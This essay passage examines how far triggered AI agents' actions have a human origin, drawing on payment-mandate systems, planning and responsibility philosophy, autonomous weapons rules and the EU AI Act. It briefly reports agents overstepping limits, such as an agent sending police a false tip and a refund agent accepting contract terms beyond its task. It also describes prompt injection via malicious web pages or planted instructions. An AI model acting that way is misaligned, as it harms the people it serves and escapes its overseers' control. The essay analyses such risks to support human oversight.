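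An open mandate can restrict the merchants, products, payment methods and dates, and the amount of each payment. It can also allow repeat purchases and set a total budget. If it permits $100 a month for twelve months but has a total budget of $1,000, the agent can spend at most $1,000, not $1,200. The limit on a single payment is in cents, so $200 is `20000`, but the documentation's example of a total budget is `1000.00`, apparently in dollars. A developer who entered `20000` as the budget might therefore allow $20,000.

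AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that gives the agent enough time to finish, and its sample open mandates last one hour. But the expiry field is optional, and the documentation describes no equivalent of the 36-month lapse for mandates without an expiry.

AP2 treats every language model as a potential attacker, on the assumption that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection. Ordinary code therefore has to check a mandate's limits. A malicious web page might lead the agent to choose a bad product, but the agent still couldn't spend $500 under a $200 mandate.

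Preventing duplicate purchases is harder. The agent's software must not sign a second purchase under the same open mandate unless it receives a signed rejection of the first. If faulty software signs one anyway, the payment companies may reject it, but AP2 doesn't require them to. If they don't, the agent could spend $400 under a mandate that limits each payment to $200.

### Visa and Mastercard

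AP2 defines the evidence for a payment but doesn't move money. For card purchases, the card networks move the money, and they have their own arrangements for agents. These arrangements replace the card number with a *token*, so the agent never needs the number.

Visa's Intelligent Commerce system ties each token to one agent, and the cardholder uses a passkey to confirm what they have asked the agent to buy. Cardholders can limit spending and the types of merchant, according to VentureBeat's *Visa launches Intelligent Commerce platform letting AI agents swipe your card*. Visa says the agent can enter the token in a shop's ordinary guest checkout, so a small merchant may not need new software. But a merchant that sees only a normal checkout form presumably can't compare the cart with the customer's instructions.

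Mastercard allows only registered agents to pay. Mastercard and Google also developed Verifiable Intent, which links the customer's identity, their instructions and the resulting purchase in one tamper-resistant record. According to a summary by Legal Context Protocol, the identity record lasts about a year. The instructions last about 15 minutes if the customer is present, and between 24 hours and 30 days if the agent will act alone. The Paypers' *Mastercard introduces Verifiable Intent co-developed with Google* reports that a merchant can use the record to decide whether to ask for confirmation when the customer is absent.

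The two systems overlap substantially because Visa's *Intelligent Commerce* also offers tools for managing mandates. The main difference is that Visa's description emphasises controls inside its own network, while Mastercard has published a format that other networks can use. Google describes that format as compatible with AP2.

A signed instruction helps in a dispute only if it reaches whoever decides the dispute. Merchants, card issuers and networks don't yet routinely exchange this information, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). EMVCo, the body that maintains the technical standards for payment cards, has released a draft framework for sharing it and asked for comments.

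### Two concert tickets

Suppose the shop's support lead wants to see a band that is playing on Friday 12 March and Saturday 13 March, but she can only go on Friday. The tickets go on sale at ten one morning, when she will be in a meeting, so she tells her agent to "buy two concert tickets when they go on sale, at most $200 in total". She forgets to say that the tickets must be for Friday.

| Fact | What settles it |
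|---|---|
| Total of $200 or less, with fees | The Payment Mandate |
| The ticket seller | The mandates, if they name one |
| Exactly two tickets | The Checkout Mandate, if it lists the tickets |
| The last moment to buy | The mandates' expiry |
| Friday or Saturday | The Checkout Mandate if it lists only one night's tickets, otherwise the agent |
| Which seats | The agent, among the tickets the mandate allows |

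The price is the easiest part. Two $88 tickets, each with a $9 fee, cost $194 in total, and the payment goes through. If the fee were $14 per ticket, the total would be $204 and the payment company would refuse it, even if the agent thought the seats were worth the price.

The date is harder because AP2 limits products by their identifiers, and the seller may not publish any before the sale opens. If so, the lead could limit only the seller and the total. The seller can require her to confirm the purchase herself, but she is in a meeting and the tickets may sell out before she can. Buying limited tickets the moment they go on sale is one of the hardest purchases to describe precisely in advance, although Google uses this kind of purchase to promote version 0.2.

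Suppose the agent buys two Saturday tickets for $194. AP2 does not decide who loses the money. Its documentation leaves disputes to the card networks and others, and offers the mandates as evidence. The likely result depends on what she signed:

- **Only Friday's tickets.** The seller should have compared the cart with the mandate and refused the sale. The records show that it didn't, so the seller should bear the loss.
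- **Either night's tickets.** The purchase matches the mandate, and the seller had no reason to suspect a mistake. She probably bears the loss unless the seller takes the tickets back or she can resell them.
- **Only Saturday's tickets, although she had asked for Friday.** If the agent drafted the mandate wrongly and she approved it without noticing, the signed record counts against her. The evidence in her favour is her conversation with the agent, which the mandate doesn't contain. She might have a claim against the agent's provider, depending on its terms and the local law.

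The third case is the most worrying because a signature makes the agent's mistake look like her decision. The approval screen should show "Saturday 13 March" in large type rather than a product code, which she wouldn't understand.

A SEPA-style refund would protect her in all three cases, but it would be hard to justify here. With a direct debit, the company that chose the amount pays for the refund, whereas a no-questions refund on the tickets would make the seller pay for a mistake by an agent the buyer chose. If the concert were less than eight weeks away, she could also attend and then ask for her money back.

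### Rules and adoption

BaFin notes that the German Civil Code already lets a customer authorize a payment beforehand or, if the bank has agreed to this, afterwards. An open mandate is harder to reconcile with *dynamic linking*, a requirement in some payment rules that ties the customer's authentication to details such as the amount and payee. When the lead approves her ticket mandate, she knows the maximum but not the price, so it isn't clear that agreeing to "at most $200" counts as agreeing to pay $194.

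Birch, who advises on digital identity and payments, argues in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (2026) that the card networks can tell a merchant that an agent is registered but can't provide legally recognized proof of whom it represents and what that person authorized. He hopes that Europe's electronic identity system, which rests on a 2014 EU regulation, will provide that proof. Without it, he expects merchants to struggle with fraud and disputes.

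Companies appear to be adopting these systems quickly. Birch reports that Visa announced live agent purchases in Europe in July 2026 with more than 30 card issuers and merchants, and that Mastercard says all its European issuers can now support such payments. However, issuers that can support these payments may not process many of them. Danske Bank and Mastercard's first payment in Denmark made entirely by an AI agent was still newsworthy in 2026, which suggests that such payments were uncommon there.

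Consumers' behaviour is less clear. Meta said in October that shopping was the most common use of its Muse agent, with an average purchase of over $200, and that 10 million people in the United States had downloaded the app in 40 days. But Mastercard found that only one in ten people would let an agent complete a purchase on its own. Both could be true if most Muse users approve the final purchase themselves, but Meta's figures don't show whether they do. None of these figures show how often an agent bought the wrong thing or who paid for it.

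The World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), by the head of the FIDO Alliance, cites estimates that agents could handle $3 trillion to $5 trillion in transactions by 2030. This is the largest figure in circulation, but it is a forecast, so it is a poor guide to how many people now let agents buy things in their absence.

### Why email is harder to limit

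Money is easy to add up, so the lead can rely on a working $200 limit to cap the payment without predicting every mistake her agent might make. The payment company can enforce the limit without understanding the concert, the agent or her reasons. If something goes wrong, returning the $194 also repairs most of the damage.

An email has no equivalent of a price that a system could cap. The shop could limit its refund agent to 50 emails a night, but a single email containing the customer list would do more harm than 50 clumsy apologies. Similarly, the Philadelphia police received only one false tip. A mail server can count messages and check addresses, but assessing a message's possible effects requires interpreting its text, probably with another language model, which can also be wrong. An email also can't be taken back once the recipient has read it.

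Some payment limits can also be applied to messages. A list of permitted recipients works like a list of permitted payees. An agent that can only reply to the person who wrote to it can't send the customer list to a stranger unless that stranger has written to it.

Payment limits also bound only what they measure, although AP2 describes the worst-case financial and logical effects of a bad choice as "strictly bounded". If the lead has already booked a $300 hotel room for Friday, the wrong tickets could cost her more than the $200 she authorized. Ten separate mandates of $200 could cost her $2,000 in total, unless her card or her agent's software has an overall limit. A cheap purchase can also be dangerous or illegal.

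The shop can still set different rules for refunds and messages. At 3 a.m., its agent could pay refunds within its limits and send each customer a fixed message, with ordinary code filling in the name, order number and amount. If a reply needs the agent's own wording, the agent could hold it as a draft until the lead arrives.

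## Whether each action still has a human origin

The refund for the cracked mug is easy to trace to the support lead and the customer, and it would probably count legally as the shop's own act. But the lead may still wonder whether she decided to pay this customer. There are three main answers to that question.

**A trigger only delays a person's request.** The clearest example is a one-off task in Claude Code, which a programmer can schedule by typing "clean up feature flag in one week". (A feature flag is a switch that turns part of a program on or off.) According to Anthropic, Claude confirms the exact date and time before saving the task, which turns itself off after it runs. If the programmer had waited a week and asked for the cleanup then, Claude would have done much the same work, so the timer seems to have changed very little. Microsoft applies this reasoning to triggered agents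 in general, describing them as acting only on their author's design and instructions. The best argument for this view is that people's actions often take effect later. Someone who posts a letter on Monday has still written to the person who opens it on Thursday. Rejecting the view also risks giving people an easy excuse, since the lead could avoid blame for a bad refund by putting it on a timer.

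**The configurer authorizes a class of actions but does not initiate each one.** The lead can't have decided to refund this customer when she wrote the instruction, because his mug hadn't arrived yet. Anthropic's rule that saving an instruction assigns a task but doesn't give consent to each step fits this view. So does the fact that the lead could defend the policy from memory but would have to look up why this customer got $18. A manager who writes a refund policy for human staff is in a similar position, except that a staff member then decides each case, whereas no person does when an agent applies the policy.

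Almost everything a computer does can be traced back to a person, but the link can be too remote to count as a human origin. Knight Capital's programmers wrote Power Peg, but it would be odd to say that they decided on the 4 million trades in 2012. If every such link counted, every action would have a human origin and the phrase would be useless. *Operationalising human control*, a Grounded Curiosity article on autonomous weapons, takes the strict position that a person's earlier input cannot replace control while the weapon is in use. Few people would demand that of a refund, so the difficulty is deciding how close the link must be.

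### Plans and when to reconsider them

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), the philosopher Bratman gives two reasons why people form intentions for the future instead of deciding when the time comes. Careful thought takes time, which they may not have when they need to act. Deciding early also helps them coordinate with other people and with their own later activities.

Such plans are usually partial. Bratman intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday but hasn't settled how to get to the airport. The plan requires him to find a way there and also limits his options. He can't take the afternoon limousine because it clashes with meeting a friend, which leaves a taxi or a bus.

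The instruction "Refund small complaints" is partial in the same way, because it settles the aim and leaves the details for later. This supports the view that a trigger only delays a request, since filling in details is a normal part of carrying out a plan. But the traveller who decided to fly also picks the taxi, whereas at the shop the lead makes the plan and the agent completes it, perhaps in a way she would not have chosen.

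Bratman also explains why people should usually stick to their plans. A plan that someone reopens every hour is little use for coordinating anything. New information can affect a plan in three ways:

- It can **oblige** the person to reconsider, as when they learn that they can't do what they intended.
- It can **make no difference**, as when they find one more reason to go ahead.
- It can **prompt** them to reconsider without obliging them to. Bratman's example is someone who arrives at a theatre and finds that the tickets cost more than expected, though still an affordable amount.

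People can't deliberate about every prompt, so they rely on habits of noticing what matters. Bratman considers such a habit reasonable if it serves the person's aims well enough in the long run. A person can therefore reasonably carry out a plan that they would have dropped if they had reconsidered it.

An instruction can still be current even if its author would now write it differently. If rewording her instruction would save the lead $6 a month, but finding the right wording would take her an hour each month, she is right to leave it alone.

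But her habit is reasonable only while she can see what might prompt her to reconsider. If the shop changes courier and nobody tells her that refunds have tripled, she hasn't chosen to keep the old plan, because she doesn't know there is anything to reconsider. Whether an intention is current therefore depends less on when its owner last thought about it than on whether they would hear about important changes.

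Bratman ends with a conjecture about machines. A person who sees that dropping a plan would obviously be better, even after counting the trouble of rethinking it, should drop it unless they have reason to distrust their own judgement. But the designer of an artificial planner can choose the strategy that works best over time, even one that holds the machine to its plan when a change looks obviously better. The $20 cap on the shop's refund tool is such a strategy. At 3 a.m. the agent might conclude that a $90 refund is obviously right, but a customer may have written the email to make it look that way.

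### Responsibility gaps

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) describes how responsibility for machines is traditionally assigned. The operator is responsible for what a machine does as long as it works as the manufacturer specified. Otherwise, the manufacturer is responsible. The operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator because the operator can learn from it what to expect. Someone who burns down a house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is at fault.

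Matthias argues that this arrangement breaks down for machines that learn while they work. In one example, the lifts in an office building adapt to how people move around it. They leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs the company a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lifts had changed their own settings since installation. Matthias argues that it is unjust to blame anyone for a result that nobody had enough control to prevent. Society must therefore either stop using such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or accept a *responsibility gap*.

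Triggered agents fit the argument that an autonomous agent acts outside its creator's "observation horizon", so the creator may learn of a fault only much later. Anthropic's false tip to the Philadelphia police went unnoticed for 72 days.

The rest of Matthias's argument fits the refund agent less well. The agent's model doesn't normally learn between runs, although its notes may change and somebody may replace the model. Matthias also moves too quickly from "nobody could predict this action" to "nobody can fairly answer for it". The lead can be fairly sure that the agent will misread some emails, even though she can't predict which ones. Matthias allows for something similar in a footnote, where the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without proper warning of the dangers.

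The shop can also leave the agent switched off, an option Matthias thinks society does not have with such machines. A rover on Mars has to steer itself because radio signals take too long to arrive, but a customer with a cracked mug can wait until nine. If the lead knows that the agent makes mistakes and uses it anyway to save work, it isn't unfair to hold her responsible for that choice. A responsibility gap remains when the agent does the kind of thing a careful person would not have expected, such as when a refund agent accepts a courier's new contract terms in order to download an invoice.

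### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, try to specify what kind of control would prevent such gaps. "Meaningful human control" had become a popular demand in the debate on autonomous weapons, but policymakers and engineers had no detailed account of what it meant. They argue that being present is not enough, because a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on is part of the process but controls very little of it. The same could be true of a lead who approves 50 refunds before a meeting.

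They propose two conditions, both of which a system must meet.

**Tracking** means that the system responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts those reasons depend on. If the reasons or facts had been different, its behaviour would have changed to match. A good record doesn't prove this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It gave the right answers, but it did so by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

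The refund agent could have a similar fault. Suppose it pays whenever an email includes a photograph. As long as only honest customers send one, every refund looks correct. The lead could test for this by changing one fact at a time. She could send the same complaint and photograph with an order number that doesn't exist, then with a $180 vase instead of a mug, and see whether the agent's answer changes.

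**Tracing** means that the system's actions lead back to at least one person who properly understands them. That person must be able to understand what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that other people may fairly hold them responsible for it.

The idea comes from cases like drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk to control the car when it crashes, but is still responsible because they chose to drink before driving. By the same reasoning, being asleep at 3 a.m. doesn't excuse the lead, because she was awake when she switched the agent on.

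Tracing requires the same person to meet both parts of the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but regard its use as the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody is in control, even though both groups can be identified. Something similar could happen at the shop if the engineers who built the model know how often it misreads emails, while the lead knows she will be blamed for mistakes but believes the model never misreads an email.

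The two conditions don't specify how responsive a system must be or whose reasons matter most. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say this depends on the setting, and that a robot in healthcare should respond more readily to signs of distress than one in a shop. People can therefore accept both conditions and still disagree about the refund agent.

An action can meet the conditions and still be wrong. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is in control of the weapon, and a shop owner who tells an agent to reject every valid complaint is in control of the agent. Both actions clearly have a human origin, which makes the person easier to blame.

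### Weapons that fire on a sensor reading

A landmine is a very simple triggered system. A soldier chooses where to lay it, but the person who steps on it determines when it explodes, perhaps decades later. An autonomous weapon is more selective. According to *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law*, by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), such a weapon, once active, strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a general "target profile". The user therefore doesn't choose, or even know, exactly what it will hit, when or where. A report quoted in the trade publication Verdict describes this as more "distance in time, space and understanding" between the decision to use force and its consequences.

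Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report that military ethicists disagree about whether people can keep control at that distance. Roorda argues that they can if commanders follow proper planning procedures, such as NATO's, even when no person takes part in the attack itself. Asaro argues that somebody must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a person can be in control without being nearby in space or time, but they doubt that following a procedure is enough, because a commander may complete every step without understanding the weapon.

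The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and those whose effects people can't sufficiently understand or predict. For other autonomous weapons, it proposes limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of their use. It would allow these weapons only where no civilians are present, and would require people to supervise them and be able to switch them off in time.

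*Autonomous weapons* explains that limits on duration, area and scale help people exercise judgement over a *specific* attack. A commander may know what will be on one square kilometre of ground for the next hour, but probably not what will cross ten square kilometres over the next day.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose civilian vehicles that happen to fit the target profile appear at a rate of 0.1 per square kilometre per hour. The expected number of wrong matches is then

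0.1 × area × hours

The formula gives 0.1 for one square kilometre and one hour, and 24 for ten square kilometres and 24 hours, although the weapon and its software are the same. A narrower target profile reduces the first number in the formula, and limits on area and duration reduce the other two.

These limits are still proposals. UN-backed talks in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The talks work by consensus, so any country can block an agreement. Brazil and six other countries also failed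 in their effort to open negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control.

Office agents differ from these weapons in several ways, not all of which favour the agents. Most obviously, they do less harm. The shop can ask a customer to return $18, so requiring a human decision for every refund, as Asaro does for every attack, would be excessive. Customers also write to the shop because they want it to act, whereas people who step on a mine don't mean to set it off. And an agent can read an explanation and decide to do nothing.

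A soldier who lays a mine doesn't know when it will go off or whom it will hurt, but does know that it can only explode. The owner of an agent with an inbox and several tools doesn't know what action it will take, so in that respect the owner knows less than the soldier.

The shop could still use the Red Cross's limits in a milder form. An expiry date would limit how long the agent runs, and a short list of accounts and tools would replace the limit on area. The shop could restrict the "targets" by letting the agent handle only complaints about damaged goods. The time limit would be much longer, because an agent that had to stop after an hour couldn't handle complaints overnight.

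### Five questions

These arguments suggest five questions to ask about any action by a triggered agent.

1. **Is there an identifiable person?** Tracing requires somebody who was entitled to make the decision. A shared account isn't a person, and a stranger who plants an instruction is the wrong person. In the Cline case, whoever published the unauthorized release was human too.
2. **Did that person foresee this kind of action?** The lead needn't have foreseen the mug. It is enough that a refund for a broken item is the sort of thing she expected.
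3. **Is the intention current?** On Bratman's account, an old intention can be perfectly good, provided that its owner would hear of a reason to change it.
4. **Can someone stop it in time?** The Red Cross asks for timely intervention in attacks. For an office agent, "in time" means before the effect becomes hard to reverse, which may be hours for a draft and seconds for an email.
5. **How many machine decisions lie between?** Each one is another chance for the agent to depart from what the person wanted.

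For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the number of software layers between a person and an effect doesn't matter as long as the system still tracks the person's reasons. A high number is only a warning sign. If each decision independently has a 95% chance of being one the owner would accept, the chance that the owner would accept all of them is 86% for three decisions, 60% for ten and 8% for fifty. Real agents may do better, because a later step can correct an earlier one.

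The table applies the questions to five typical cases.

| | Identifiable person | Foresaw this kind of action | Intention current | Can stop it in time | Machine decisions between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly report | The owner | Yes | Usually, if the owner reads it | Rarely, but a correction is easy | Few: what to include |
| Pull-request review | The owner, plus the programmer who opened the request | Yes, if the agent only comments | Usually, if the team updates its checklist | Yes, before a person merges the change | Several: what is wrong and how serious it is |
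| Public inbox agent | The owner, plus a sender who may be lying | Refunds in general, but not every story | Only if policy changes reach the instruction | Only if the shop delays payments | Several: whether to believe, what counts as small, how to reply |
| Self-paced loop | The person who typed the request | The task, but not each round | Usually at first, less so after days | Yes, while the person is checking on it | Many: timing and work in every round |
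| Orphaned job | Only a former owner | Perhaps, when it was new | Nobody can say | Only if someone discovers it | As many as before, with nobody checking them |

The answers to the five questions can't simply be added up. Without an identifiable person, most of the other questions can't be asked, because there is nobody whose foresight or intention could count. The remaining answers can make up for each other to some extent. For example, it hardly matters that nobody can stop the nightly report, because its owner expected it and can correct it the next morning. But an email containing the customer list would be a serious failure even if the agent had made only one decision.

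Small changes to a task can also move it to a different row. In Anthropic's example of nightly maintenance, the agent does more than write a report. It reads new issues, labels them and assigns each to a team member based on which part of the code it concerns. Those people may start work before anyone has checked the assignments. In another Anthropic example, a review agent comments on security, performance and style so that human reviewers can concentrate on design. If the team also lets the agent approve and merge changes, new code can reach customers without anyone looking at it.

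Unlike the others, the self-paced loop starts with a typed request. That request gives the start of the work a clear human origin but doesn't guarantee one for everything that follows. In the first minutes, the programmer knows that the agent is watching the tests and roughly what it will do. By the sixth day, the agent has chosen the time of every later round, and the programmer may have forgotten about it.

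An orphaned job can do exactly what its former owner asked and still fail the first question. The bookkeeper's payroll check might keep catching mistakes for months after she left. Nobody is in a position to defend what it does or notice when it should change, though lacking a human origin doesn't make it harmful. The shop can fix this by finding a new owner who reads the instruction and agrees with it. Someone who clicks "accept" without reading would put a name on the job, but tracing requires an owner who understands the instruction.

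Each of the three views is therefore right about some automations. The feature-flag task and the nightly report are little more than delayed requests. The lead authorized the kind of action the inbox agent takes, but she did not decide on each refund. The orphaned job's link to a human decision has become too weak to count as a human origin. One automation can also pass through all three stages without anyone editing it. It may start as a precise request, later meet cases its owner never considered, and then lose its owner.

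### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

European law mainly concerns the fourth question. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for faults, and stay aware of the tendency to trust machines too much. They must also be able to ignore or reverse its output and interrupt it with a stop button or similar control. The amount of oversight required depends on the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

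The article doesn't generally require a person to start or approve each action. It comes closest for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The refund agent is almost certainly not high-risk. If the shop had an agent that screened job applications overnight, the article would apply, and the agent's design would matter more than the hour it ran. A manager could read its shortlist at nine and overrule it, but overruling it would do much less good if the agent had already emailed the rejections at three, because some applicants might have accepted other jobs.

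### Whether triggers turn a tool into an agent

Whether tools act only when someone asks depends on what counts as asking. If a trigger only delays a request, then the lead did ask for the refund, and even an agent that runs all night acts only when asked. If she instead authorized a class of actions, she asked for refunds in general, but nobody asked for this particular one. The claim is therefore partly about software and partly a judgement about how far a person's request extends.

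It also makes the wrong cases look alike. The following examples vary who starts the work and how much the software has to decide.

| | Little discretion | Much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| A person types a request | "Refund this customer $18" | "Sort out all the complaints as you think best" |
| A trigger fires | A program refunds every order that the warehouse marks as returned | The agent triages new complaints and refunds small ones |

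Starting without a request does not make a program an agent. The warehouse program in the bottom row starts this way, as a thermostat does, and has no more judgement than one. The two examples on the right have much more in common than the two in the bottom row. In both, the software decides whom to believe, how much to pay and what to write, and the person could not have listed the results beforehand.

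How much the software can decide therefore matters more than who starts the run, at least for determining whose choice an action was. A fixed refund rule doesn't become an agent because a trigger starts it, and a broad assignment remains imprecise even when a person types it. Someone who wants to keep software tool-like should first limit what it can decide, then consider whether it waits for a prompt.

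A good objection to this is that a trigger removes the person who would otherwise be there when the work begins. Someone who types "sort out all the complaints" may watch the first few refunds and can stop the agent after one mistake. A trigger can repeat the same broad assignment every night for a year. If the agent handles 50 complaints a night, one sentence typed once covers about 18,000 decisions about refunds. Triggers greatly increase how often software uses its discretion while nobody is watching, even though they don't create that discretion.

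The warehouse program can also run 18,000 times, but that is much less concerning because the lead knew from the start what each run would do. Agents that combine wide discretion with an unattended trigger need the most care, and vendors promote that combination. If the shop needs an agent with that much freedom, someone should be there to start it and look at what it does.
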